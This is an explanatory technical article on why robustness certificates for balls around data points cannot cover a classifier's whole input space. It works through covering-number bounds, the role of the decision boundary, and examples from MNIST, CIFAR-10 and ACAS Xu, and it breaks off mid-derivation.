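# Why certifying balls around data points does not certify a whole input space

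## Local certificates, global robustness and what it means to cover a space

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels, such as the digits 0 to 9. A local robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of one given input. Interest in these proofs grew in the 2010s, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make an accurate neural network switch its answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and a certificate rules out adversarial examples within the stated distance of the given input.

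Safety engineers usually want a guarantee that covers more than one neighbourhood. A network that steers an aircraft, for example, should behave well on every input its sensors can deliver. A natural approach is to collect local certificates until their neighbourhoods cover the input space, which can work for a system with a few inputs. For images, the number of neighbourhoods needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and covering the places where the label changes is a further problem.

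### Classifiers and balls

An input is a list of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and the box [0,1]^d is the set of all such lists. A classifier is a function F from this box to the labels. A neural network computes F by turning the input into one score per label and returning the label with the best score.

Each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which can be written as a list of 784 brightness values, so the input dimension d is 784. The box [0,1]^784 contains every possible grey image of that size, and nearly all of them look like television static.

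The other case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype made of 45 small neural networks. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each returns one of five advisories, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Two further quantities, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory, take only a few values in the prototype, and the developers trained a separate network for each combination. With every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each network is a classifier with d = 5.

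A certificate also needs a notion of distance. The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The ball of radius r around x, meaning all inputs at distance at most r from x, is then a cube with sides of length 2r, cut off where it sticks out of the box. Within it, all pixels may change by up to r at the same time. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, so its ball is round and limits the total change across pixels. In high dimension the two shapes differ a good deal. A corner of the cube in d dimensions lies at L2 distance r√d from the centre, which is 28r for a 784-pixel image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

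### Certificates and the programs that produce them

A local robustness certificate at x with radius r proves the following statement:

for every x′ in [0,1]^d, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, then F(x′) = F(x).

Here x is fixed and only x′ varies. The set of inputs that the certificate covers is a certified ball.

The program that looks for the proof is called a verifier, and it usually works by trying to refute the statement. The margin at an input is the score of the centre's label minus the highest score among the other labels. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive, no input in the ball can change the label, and the certificate holds. Any input with a negative margin is a counterexample. The smallest margin is hard to compute exactly, so verifiers often compute lower and upper bounds on it. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that stops as soon as the lower bound is positive or the upper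 bound is negative.

The minimum is hard to compute because the network's units are nonlinear. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with 0. If we fix which units are active, the whole network is linear and the problem is easy, but n units allow up to 2^n combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 units. The Reluplex algorithm, introduced by Katz and colleagues, considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it must. This was enough to settle local robustness at five arbitrary points and five radii on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the verifier proved robustness for r = 0.025 and found a counterexample for r = 0.05. At another, it proved robustness for every radius up to 0.1, but the time rose from 6 seconds at r = 0.01 to 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at r = 0.1. Covering a space with fewer, larger balls can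 therefore make each proof take much longer.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. A complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they replace the network with a simpler object that contains all its possible outputs, but they may fail to certify a robust ball.

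A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every query only if it has unlimited time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a test of six image classifiers with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year's competition. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, and for one network 14.33% did.

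Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a network on a computer rounds, so a proof may not hold exactly for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to a property's boundary may or may not count as a counterexample, depending on the numerical details of how the network runs. Some certificates also have a stated chance of error. The randomized smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues builds a new classifier that returns the class the original predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. It estimates the certified L2 radius by sampling, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

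### Certified accuracy

The usual summary of many certificates is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label holds throughout the ball. It never exceeds ordinary accuracy and is often far below it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, one network listed by Ladner and colleagues has 57.19% accuracy but 35.49% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Undecided queries count as failures. Another network in the same list has a certified accuracy of 60.28% at radius 2/255 with 14.33% of queries undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

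High ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to certified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, and all reached about 99.5% accuracy. For each network, they tried to certify the balls of L-infinity radius 0.007 around 100 test images. They certified an average of 54.3% of the balls, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The average was 81.6% at radius 0.006 and 22.3% at radius 0.008.

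A certified accuracy of 35.49% on 10,000 test images means that 3,549 balls were certified. Extending that result to the classifier as a whole requires an assumption about all the inputs outside those balls.

### One free input or two

Global robustness is the property that any two inputs of the domain within distance r of each other get the same label:

for every x₁ and every x₂ in [0,1]^d, if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ r, then F(x₁) = F(x₂).

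The global formula looks almost the same as the local one, but the centre of the ball can now vary too. The essential difference, according to Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, is that a global query compares two runs of the network, whereas a local query concerns only one. A verifier can compare two runs by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of units and removes the restriction to a small region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that, with Reluplex, local queries were feasible for networks of several hundred units and global queries for networks of a few dozen.

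Global robustness, taken literally, is impossible for any classifier that uses more than one label on the box, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Researchers have therefore loosened the definition in different ways. Katz and colleagues require only that nearby inputs receive similar scores, within a tolerance ε. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, still require equal labels but let the classifier abstain on a strip between the classes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition in the literature, so the meaning of a "global robustness" claim depends on the definition used. Here, "global robustness" without a qualifier means the strict property.

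### What a list of certificates covers

Suppose a verifier has produced N certificates, each proving that F is constant on a ball around one of the inputs x₁ to x_N. These certificates establish the label of every input in the union of the balls, but prove nothing about inputs outside it. The gap is the part of the domain that lies in no certified ball. The certificates support a claim about the labels on the whole domain only if the gap is empty.

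For example, suppose the domain is the interval from 0 to 1 and r = 0.1, so that each ball is an interval of length 0.2. Five balls centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the domain, but four cannot, because their lengths add up to only 0.8. Removing the ball at 0.5 leaves the stretch between 0.4 and 0.6 uncovered. The other four certificates are compatible both with a classifier that changes its label once in that stretch and with one that changes it a thousand times. More computation on those four balls would not distinguish the two classifiers.

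The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius r whose union contains the set. It is 5 in the example, and for the box [0,1]^d it grows exponentially with d. This is a best case because it assumes that the centres can be placed optimally, whereas the dataset determines where test images lie, and the balls around them often overlap. The covering number also does not account for whether a verifier can certify each ball, and a single failed query can leave part of the set uncovered.

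Covering a set S of inputs in the box with certified balls of radius r determines the label of every input in S, but does not show that each input is itself robust at radius r. If x′ lies at distance s from the centre of a certified ball, the certificate guarantees x′ a robust neighbourhood of radius only r − s, because any larger ball around x′ may extend outside the certified one. At the edge of the ball, this guaranteed radius is zero. Certificates of radius 2r would show that every input in S is robust at radius r, provided that the balls of radius r around the same centres already cover S.

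The same logic works for pieces of other shapes and for properties other than a constant label. For example, one ACAS Xu requirement is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead in certain conditions. This requirement applies to each input separately, so a verifier can divide the region into boxes and check them one at a time. If every box passes and the boxes leave no gap, the requirement holds throughout the region. The advisory can vary within a box as long as it is never "clear of conflict", so verified boxes can cover the whole region even where a decision boundary runs through it.

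Most published verification does not try to cover the whole input space. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes that the main weakness of the approach is that researchers assert robustness on a finite validation set. Katz and colleagues had already cautioned that robustness need not carry over to unchecked points, and suggested random test points as a partial remedy. The situation has not changed much. According to a benchmark description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, most existing benchmarks consider only small sets around data samples or part of the state space.

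### A stable label and a correct one

A certificate proves that the label stays the same within the ball, even if that label is wrong. If a network classifies a handwritten 7 as a 1, a verifier may well certify the ball around that image, proving that the network misclassifies the original and every slight variation of it in the ball.

Certified accuracy excludes this case because it requires the correct label at the centre. But it can still conflate the share of all test inputs that are both certified and correct with the share of certified inputs that are correct. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) separates the two. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, the paper's method scored 95% on the first measure, while two baselines scored 2% and 39%. All the methods scored close to 100% on the second, so a method can be correct on nearly all the inputs it certifies while certifying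 very few.

Even when the network classifies the centre correctly, a valid certificate can cover inputs it gets wrong, because the true label may change inside the ball while the network's answer stays the same. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, searched for such inputs and found that networks trained for robustness were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed such images to 40 people. When people saw a new label, networks that were more robust to small perturbations tended to agree with them less often.

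Correctness is harder to prove over a whole domain, because the proof needs a reference to compare the network's outputs with. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) argues that global robustness measured against true labels can hardly be verified because the input space is large and no such reference exists. For example, an image of static has no correct digit label. The ACAS Xu networks do have a reference, since they were meant to replace a large lookup table of advisories, and Katz and colleagues found an input on which one network was inconsistent with the table.

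The evidence on how much of an input space certified regions can cover comes from proofs about the number of balls and the decision boundary, measurements of and attacks on image classifiers, verification runs on clusters of data, and complete tilings of systems with few inputs. Other work seeks a domain-wide guarantee without tiling, using queries over the whole domain, certificates issued as each input arrives, or random samples.

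## Proofs by counting: how many balls a cover needs

In the L-infinity norm, the covering number of the box [0,1]^d has an exact formula:

N = ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The formula is pure geometry, so it gives a minimum for any real collection of certificates.

### Cubes: an exact count

A cover needs at most m^d balls, where m = ⌈1/(2r)⌉. Cutting each side of the box into m equal pieces divides the box into m^d small cubes. Each small cube has sides of length 1/m, which is at most 2r, so every input in it lies within r of its centre. Placing one ball at the centre of each small cube therefore covers the box.

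To see that fewer balls cannot do it, mark m evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 on each axis, with both ends included. Neighbouring values are 1/(m−1) apart. Since m−1 is less than 1/(2r), this spacing is more than 2r. Combining the marked values across all d axes gives m^d inputs, and any two of them differ by more than 2r in at least one coordinate. No ball of radius r can contain two such inputs, so each of them needs a ball of its own. (If m is 1, a single ball covers the box and there is nothing to prove.)

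For r = 0.1, m is 5. The grid has the same five centres on each axis as the earlier cover of the interval from 0 to 1. For the inputs that need separate balls, each coordinate is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Researchers in robot motion planning use the same result to spread sample points evenly. LaValle (2020), in *Making good grids*, calls the optimal arrangement a Sukharev grid and states the bound as a distance for a given number of points. However we place k points in the box, some input lies at least 1/(2⌊k^(1/d)⌋) from the nearest one, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 3,125 points in five dimensions, this distance is 0.1. With 3,124 points it rises to 0.125, which a grid of only 1,024 points already achieves, so the other 2,100 points don't reduce it.

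The table applies the formula to a few cases. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072.

| Input | d | r | m | Balls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 3,125 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.025 | 20 | 3,200,000 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 5 | about 10^548 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.007 | 72 | about 10^1456 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 16 | about 10^3699 |

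A computer could handle the number of balls needed for ACAS Xu at either radius, although feasibility also depends on how much computation each proof takes. With r = 0.1, a uniform cover needs just under 10 million balls at d = 10 and about 10^14 at d = 20, so it becomes impractical well before 784 inputs. Le and Cao's MNIST networks often failed certification even at a radius of 0.007, so covering the MNIST box for networks like theirs would take closer to 10^1456 balls than 10^548.

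The MNIST training set has 60,000 images. Suppose a verifier certified a ball of radius 0.1 around each one. Each ball is a cube with sides of 0.2, so it fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the box. Together the balls fill at most 60,000 times that, which is less than 10^−543 of the box.

Even this figure is too generous, because balls around similar digits overlap and the balls stick out of the box. MNIST digits have a black background, so most pixels in an image are exactly 0. For each of those pixels, half the ball's width lies below 0, outside the box. If 600 pixels are black, the part of the ball inside the box is smaller than the whole ball by a factor of 2^600, or about 10^181.

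Covering even part of the box still takes an enormous number of cube-shaped balls. Covering a share p of its volume takes at least p/(2r)^d balls, so for MNIST at r = 0.1, covering one per cent takes at least about 10^546. Low coverage by volume does not prove that the certificates miss anything important, because most of the box consists of images that look like static. Measurements of real data are needed to tell whether covering only the realistic images would take far fewer balls.

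### Packing and covering

The lower bound for cubes relied on finding many inputs that are far apart. The packing number P(s) of a set is the largest number of points in it that are pairwise more than s apart. Mathematicians call such points a packing because balls of radius s/2 around them do not touch.

Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, a textbook on random objects with many dimensions, proves that packing and covering numbers bracket each other. If N(r) is the covering number at radius r, then

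P(2r) ≤ N(r) ≤ P(r).

The left inequality follows from the argument used for the grid. Two points more than 2r apart cannot share a ball of radius r, so a cover has at least as many balls as the packing has points. The right inequality comes from choosing inputs one at a time, each more than r from all those already chosen, until no more can be added. Every input is then within r of a chosen one, because otherwise it could have been added. The chosen inputs are therefore the centres of a cover, and they also form a packing at distance r.

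This gives a practical recipe for building a cover of any set, under any distance. It also gives a way to prove that a cover must be large without computing a volume, which is useful for finite sets such as the corners of the box.

For the box in the L-infinity norm, P(2r) and N(r) both equal m^d. With round balls they can differ, even in the plane. A unit square can contain at most three points that are pairwise more than 1 apart, but covering it takes four discs of radius 0.5. Discs that don't overlap leave gaps, so a cover has to use overlapping discs.

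Exact counts for round balls are therefore rare. LaValle notes that the best placement of a given number of points in a three-dimensional cube is unsolved for most numbers. In four dimensions, Joós's *Covering the Unit Cube by Equal Balls* solves only one case, finding the smallest radius at which eight equal balls cover the cube. For images, where d is in the hundreds or thousands, we have to use bounds.

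### Round balls: the bound from volume

The simplest bound compares volumes. N balls cannot cover the box unless their volumes add up to at least the volume of the box, which is 1. If V_d is the volume of the d-dimensional ball of radius 1, then a ball of radius r has volume V_d r^d, and so

N ≥ 1/(V_d r^d), with V_d = π^(d/2)/Γ(1 + d/2).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When d is even, Γ(1 + d/2) is the factorial of d/2. This factorial eventually grows much faster than the power of π in the numerator, so V_d shrinks towards zero. V_d is 3.14 for d = 2, peaks at 5.26 for d = 5, and falls to 0.026 by d = 20.

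In CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 is enough to change one colour value by half its range. With d = 3,072, V_d is about 10^−3466 and 0.5^3072 is about 10^−925, so a ball of this radius has a volume of about 10^−4390. A cover therefore needs at least about 10^4390 balls.

The L2 ball of radius 0.5 around the mid-grey image touches all 6,144 faces of the box but fills only 10^−4390 of its volume. The rest lies further out, towards the corners. In the L-infinity norm, the ball with the same centre and radius is the whole box.

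An approximation of the factorial makes the dependence on d easier to see. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions*, derive from it that a ball of radius δ√d has volume below (δ√(2πe))^d. Here √(2πe) is about 4.13, and 1/4.13 is 0.242. Setting r = δ√d and inverting gives

N > (0.242√d / r)^d.

Like the formula for cubes, this one is a base raised to the power d. Here the base also grows with d, so for a fixed radius the bound grows faster than exponentially. At r = 0.5 and d = 3,072, the base is about 27. Hinrichs and colleagues use the estimate to prove that computing the integral of a smooth function in d dimensions can take exponentially many evaluations. They construct a function that is zero at every sampled point and large over most of the remaining space, so its integral can't be inferred from the samples.

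The volume bound requires exponentially many balls as long as r is clearly below 0.242√d, which is about 13.4 for CIFAR-10. At exactly that threshold the bound is only about 1,300 balls, and at 13.5 it is below 1 and therefore uninformative. A radius of 13.4 is very large by the standards of certification, because it allows every colour value in the photograph to change by about 62 levels at once.

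### The corners of the box

Balls larger than this can still fail to cover the box, because much of each ball lies outside it and the corners are hard to reach. Zhigljavsky and Noonan (2020), in *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization*, studied how to cover as much of a cube as possible with a limited number of balls, typically 64 to 1,024 in 10 to 50 dimensions. They advise, "do not try to cover the vertices". The cube has too many corners, and a ball of radius at most 0.5 centred on a corner of [0,1]^d has only 2^−d of its volume inside the cube.

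They settle for 90% or 95% coverage, which makes a great difference for round balls with a large radius. They approximate how much of a cube a ball covers by treating the squared distance from the ball's centre to a random point of the cube as normally distributed. For CIFAR-10, this approximation implies that one ball of radius 16 around the mid-grey image covers about half the volume of the box, and one of radius 16.2 covers about 90%.

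To cover all the corners of the box, the balls must cover every image whose values are all 0 or 1. The L2 distance between two corners is the square root of the number of values in which they differ, so two corners are more than 2r apart if they differ in more than 4r² values. Vershynin gives a lower bound on how many strings of zeros and ones of length d can all differ from one another in more than a given number of places. The bound is 2^d divided by the number of strings that can be made from a given string by changing at most that many places.

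For r = 13.4, 4r² is about 718, and the bound gives more than 10^199 corners that differ pairwise in more than 718 places. Each of these corners needs its own ball. At r = 16, where one ball covers half the volume, the corners alone require more than 10^75 balls. This argument stops working at about r = 19.6, where 4r² reaches half of d. A single ball centred on the mid-grey image covers the whole box once r reaches √d/2, about 27.7, which is the distance from that image to any corner.

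High dimension alone does not make a set hard to cover. Vershynin also shows that a polytope (a solid with flat faces) that has M corners and fits inside a ball of radius 1 can be covered by M^k balls of radius 1/√k, for any whole number k. The dimension does not appear in this bound. The theorem does not help with the box, because the box has M = 2^d corners and the bound therefore still grows exponentially with d.

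### How much round balls must overlap

The volume bound would be exact if balls could fill the box without overlapping or sticking out. Cubes can do this but round balls cannot, so a cover by round balls needs more balls than the bound gives. The usual measure of overlap is the covering density, the average number of balls that contain a point, which is 1 for a grid of cubes.

In the 1950s, C. A. Rogers proved that translated copies of any convex body can cover d-dimensional space with a density of at most d ln d + d ln ln d + 5d. For d = 3,072, this bound is about 46,000. *On some covering problems in geometry* (Naszódi, 2014) gives a new proof of results of this kind. For round balls, Dumer (2006) reduced the bound's leading term from d ln d to (d ln d)/2 in *Covering spheres with spheres*.

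Coxeter, Few and Rogers proved that the density of a cover with round balls is at least about e^(−3/2) d, or 0.223d, when d is large. Bukh, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Covering large-dimensional Euclidean spaces by random translates of a given convex body* that this lower bound and Dumer's upper bound are still the best known, and that closing the gap between them is a major open problem.

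The d ln d comes from placing balls at random. If balls are scattered at random with density ϑ, a given point remains uncovered with probability e^(−ϑ). To be sure the balls cover everything, we need to check a fine net of points spaced about 1/d of the radius apart, which has on the order of d^d points. The expected number of uncovered net points drops below 1 only when ϑ exceeds about d ln d. A lower density is enough for round balls, because two balls whose centres are much closer than r/√d overlap almost completely. Most of the argument can then use a coarser net of about d^(d/2) points, which reduces the required density to about (d/2) ln d.

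Bukh and colleagues prove that this random method cannot do better than (d ln d)/2 for any convex body. They also prove that the cube is the worst case, with d ln d, even though it is the best shape for a planned cover. For MNIST at r = 0.1, random centres would multiply the count of 10^548 by several thousand.

If N balls cover the box, repeating the arrangement in every direction covers all of space with density N V_d r^d, so the lower bound on density multiplies the volume bound on N by about 0.223d. For CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5, that factor is about 685, which raises the bound from 10^4390 to about 10^4393 if the large-d formula is already accurate at this dimension.

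An upper bound comes from a construction in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), which cuts the box into cubes small enough to fit inside a ball of radius r. Each side of the box needs ⌈√d/(2r)⌉ pieces, which is 56 here, so 56^3072 balls, or about 10^5370, are enough.

Rogers's theorem gives a much better bound. If we place his cover of the whole space over the box in a random position and keep only the balls that touch the box, the expected number of balls is the density of the cover times the volume of the box thickened by r, divided by the volume of one ball. The thickened box has a volume of about 10^154, so about 10^4549 balls are enough. Some of their centres may lie outside the box, but moving each one to the nearest point of the box leaves every input covered.

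The covering number for CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore lies between about 10^4390 and 10^4549, which is a base between 27 and about 30 raised to the power d. Mathematicians may yet improve the overlap bounds, but no improvement could bring the number below the volume bound.

### Larger radii

Training classifiers that allow larger certified balls could reduce the number of balls needed. The count for cubes is ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d, so a larger radius r reduces the base but does not change the exponent d. For CIFAR-10, doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduces the base from 16 to 8 and the count from 10^3699 to 10^2774. Another doubling gives about 10^1850, and a third gives 10^925 at r = 64/255.

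The count then stops falling until r reaches 0.5. At any smaller radius, no L-infinity ball can contain two corners of the box, so a cover needs at least 2^d balls. At r = 0.5, one ball covers the whole box. For MNIST, where d = 784, a cover with r below 0.5 needs at least 2^784 balls, or about 10^236.

Radii near 0.5 would also make the classifier useless. Halving a photograph's contrast moves every colour value halfway towards mid-grey. The result lies within 64/255 of the mid-grey image, so the ball of that radius around mid-grey contains a half-contrast version of every photograph. If a verifier certified this ball, the classifier would give the same label to a faded ship, a faded frog and a plain grey square. People easily recognise objects at half contrast, so a good classifier should not have a certificate that large around mid-grey.

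Doubling an L2 radius divides the volume bound by 2^d. At d = 3,072, 2^d is about 10^925, so the bound falls from 10^4390 at r = 0.5 to about 10^3466 at r = 1.

### Boxes with unequal sides

A certificate need not allow the same change in every coordinate. A verifier can prove a constant label on a box that is narrow in sensitive coordinates and wide in the others. If the box allows a change of r_i in coordinate i, the grid argument works as before on each axis separately, and the number of identical boxes needed is exactly

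N = ⌈1/(2r₁)⌉ × ⌈1/(2r₂)⌉ × … × ⌈1/(2r_d)⌉.

A coordinate contributes a factor of 1 only when the box spans that coordinate's whole range. Such coordinates drop out of the product, so the exponent falls from d to the number of coordinates that remain. Of the three changes, only this one can reduce the exponent.

For example, suppose an MNIST classifier ignores a frame two pixels wide around the edge of the image, and a verifier can prove that it does. The frame contains 208 pixels, which leaves 576. With r = 0.1 in each remaining pixel, the number of balls needed falls from 10^548 to about 10^403. To bring it below a million, the classifier would have to ignore all but eight pixels, since 5^8 is 390,625 and 5^9 is nearly two million.

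Boxes that are wider in some coordinates, but don't cover their full range, only reduce the average factor per coordinate. For example, doubling the width in half the coordinates divides the volume bound by 2^(d/2).

The boxes could also vary in size and shape to suit the classifier's behaviour in each part of the space. The exact product no longer applies, but volume still limits how small the boxes can all be. If a million boxes cover [0,1]^784, at least one has a volume of a millionth or more. The geometric mean of its sides is at least the 784th root of a millionth, or about 0.98. On that box, the label would have to stay constant while a typical pixel varied over 98% of its range. A trillion boxes would reduce this only to about 97%.

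### Eight-bit images

An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 levels, so the number of possible images of a given size is finite. There are 256^3072 (about 10^7398) possible CIFAR-10 images and 256^784 (about 10^1888) possible MNIST images. A cover could in principle ignore the points between these images.

The same counting works on the levels. An L-infinity ball of radius t/255, where t is a whole number, contains at most 2t + 1 levels in each coordinate, so dividing the 256 levels into runs of that length gives

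N = ⌈256/(2t + 1)⌉^d.

The lower bound again comes from points too far apart to share a ball, here images whose levels are all multiples of 2t + 1. At t = 8, a ball covers up to 17 levels per coordinate, and 256/17 rounds up to 16. A cover therefore needs 16^3072 balls, the same number as in the continuous box.

Having finitely many possible images reduces the number of balls needed only when the balls are very small. In the continuous box, the base grows without limit as r approaches zero. For 8-bit images, the base cannot exceed 256, but the exponent is still d. At a base of 256, each ball contains one image, and certifying it amounts to running the classifier once. Even if every MNIST pixel were either black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images, and at any L-infinity radius below 1, each ball would contain only its own centre.

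## Proofs about the decision boundary and about what lies in the gaps

Even 10^548 certificates could not cover the whole MNIST box unless the classifier gave every image the same label. The decision boundary prevents full coverage, whether the classifier has two inputs or 784.

### Why a full cover forces a constant label

A set is open if, for each of its points, it contains every input in the domain within some positive distance of that point. A domain is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open sets that share no points. Any domain in which a continuous path joins every pair of inputs is connected, including the box [0,1]^d.

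If open balls cover a connected domain, and the classifier gives every input in a ball the same label, then the classifier is constant on the whole domain. To prove this, let A be a label that the classifier assigns to some input. Let U be the union of the balls with label A, and V the union of all the other balls. Both sets are open, and together they cover the domain. They cannot overlap, because an input in both would have two labels. Since the domain is connected, one of the two sets must be empty. U contains an input with label A, so V is empty and every input has label A.

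A certificate for all inputs at distance at most r covers a closed ball, which includes its surface. The proof also works for finitely many closed balls, with closed sets replacing open ones. It fails for infinitely many closed balls, because they can get arbitrarily close to the boundary, but no verifier can produce infinitely many certificates.

If a classifier uses two labels, any finite collection of closed certified balls leaves a gap along the entire decision boundary. For any input z on the boundary, the balls that do not contain z all stay some distance away from it. If the balls covered everything near z, the inputs closest to z would therefore all lie in balls that contain z, and those balls all have z's label. The label would then be constant near z, so z would not be on the boundary. The gap also has positive volume, because the inputs that finitely many closed balls leave uncovered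 form an open set.

A strictly globally robust classifier would have to give every image in the box the same label. Any two images in the box differ by at most 1 in each pixel, so a straight line between them can be divided into ten steps of L-infinity length at most 0.1. If the classifier were globally robust at r = 0.1, its label could not change at any step, so a handwritten 3, a handwritten 8 and an image of static would all get the same label. The same argument works for any smaller positive radius, with more steps.

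Rounding pixels to 256 levels does not avoid the impossibility unless r is below 1/255, because we can still get from any image to any other by changing pixels one level at a time. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) make the same point about discrete inputs in general in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, noting that the impossibility returns once the radius reaches the smallest possible step.

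A finite number of certified balls could cover all realistic inputs if the domain were disconnected, with the inputs in well-separated clusters that each had one label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues show in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that this fails if the balls of radius r around the data merge into one connected region. No classifier can then be both correct and robust on all the data, unless the true label is constant. Leino and colleagues prove that robust inputs with different labels must lie more than 2r apart.

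For some tasks no such separation exists. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any of those bits changes the true label, so the correct classifier is not robust at any input.

Some verifiers create the separation themselves. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods that divide the domain by its categorical inputs, such as yes-or-no entries, and compare only inputs in the same part. This works if the label never changes within a part. An image classifier has no categorical inputs, so its whole input box would be one part.

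### How the count grows near the boundary

Finitely many balls can still come close to the boundary. To see what this costs, split the unit square down the middle with a vertical line and let the classifier give one label on each side. A certified disc cannot cross the line and has its centre in the square, so its radius is at most 1/2. The best disc has its centre on the outer edge of the square and just touches the line. At distance t from the line, it is 2√(t − t²) wide. The inputs at distance t on one side form a segment of length 1, so covering them takes at least

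1/(2√(t − t²))

discs. For t = 0.01, each disc is 0.199 wide and 6 discs are needed per side. For t = 0.0001, each is just under 0.02 wide and the number rises to 51. If we space them evenly, the same discs also cover everything further from the line, because a disc gets wider towards its centre.

In d dimensions, the inputs at distance t from the decision boundary on one side form a cube of dimension d − 1, and each certified ball covers a ball of radius at most √(t − t²) within that cube. Comparing volumes gives a lower bound on the number of certified balls that grows like t^(−(d−1)/2) as t shrinks. With five inputs, covering one side up to distance t from the boundary takes at least about 2,070 balls for t = 0.01 and about 20 million for t = 0.0001. With 784 inputs, making the gap 100 times thinner multiplies the bound by about 10^783.

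The result depends on the shape of the balls and the direction of the boundary. In the L-infinity norm the balls are squares, which fit flush against a vertical boundary. Three of them cover all but a strip as thin as we like. One fills the half that includes the boundary, and two slightly smaller ones overlap to fill most of the other half. If the boundary runs along the diagonal of the input square instead, each certified square touches it only at a corner. At distance t from the boundary, the certified square is 2t wide, measured parallel to the boundary. Covering the inputs at distance 0.01 on one side takes at least 70 squares, and covering those at 0.0001 takes at least 7,071. In d dimensions, the count for a diagonal boundary grows like t^(−(d−1)).

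These examples use the largest balls that the boundary allows, but most experiments use one radius for all inputs. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, argue against a fixed radius. Where the classes lie close together, a large radius makes balls with different labels overlap, so the classifier must misclassify some inputs. Where the classes are far apart, a small radius covers less of the space than it could. They instead assign each data point x every input that is closer to x than to any data of the other class. These regions extend up to the decision boundary of an ideal classifier but do not contain it, since an input on that boundary is equally far from both classes.

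Adaptive radii reduce the number of balls needed in the open parts of the domain, and they can cover places where a fixed radius fails. For example, a disc of radius 0.1 does not fit in a band 0.05 wide between two boundaries. But a ball's radius can never exceed its centre's distance from the boundary, so only small balls fit into the corners of a jagged boundary.

In high dimensions, a thin strip along the decision boundary can contain most of the box. Consider a classifier that labels a 784-pixel image "light" or "dark" depending on whether its average brightness exceeds 0.5. Changing every pixel by up to r can shift the average by up to about r. The average brightness of an image of random static has a standard deviation of only 0.0103. At r = 0.007, about half the box is within r of the boundary, and none of those images can be the centre of a certified ball of radius r. At r = 0.1,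 fewer than one image in 100,000 is far enough from the boundary to be the centre of such a ball.

Gourdeau and colleagues cite a proof about inputs made of d zeros and ones that holds for any classifier and any true labelling. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of all inputs, then changing on the order of √d bits is enough to get from half of all inputs to one that it misclassifies.

### What a gap can hide

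Suppose a verifier has certified a classifier F on N balls, and let z be an input in the gap. The gap is open, so it contains a small ball around z. Let G be a classifier that agrees with F everywhere except in this ball, where it returns a different label. All N certificates also hold for G. The certificates alone therefore cannot rule out an error at z, however large N is.

A neural network can implement a classifier like G at little cost. With 2d + 1 extra ReLU units it can compute

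max(0, s − |x₁ − z₁| − … − |x_d − z_d|),

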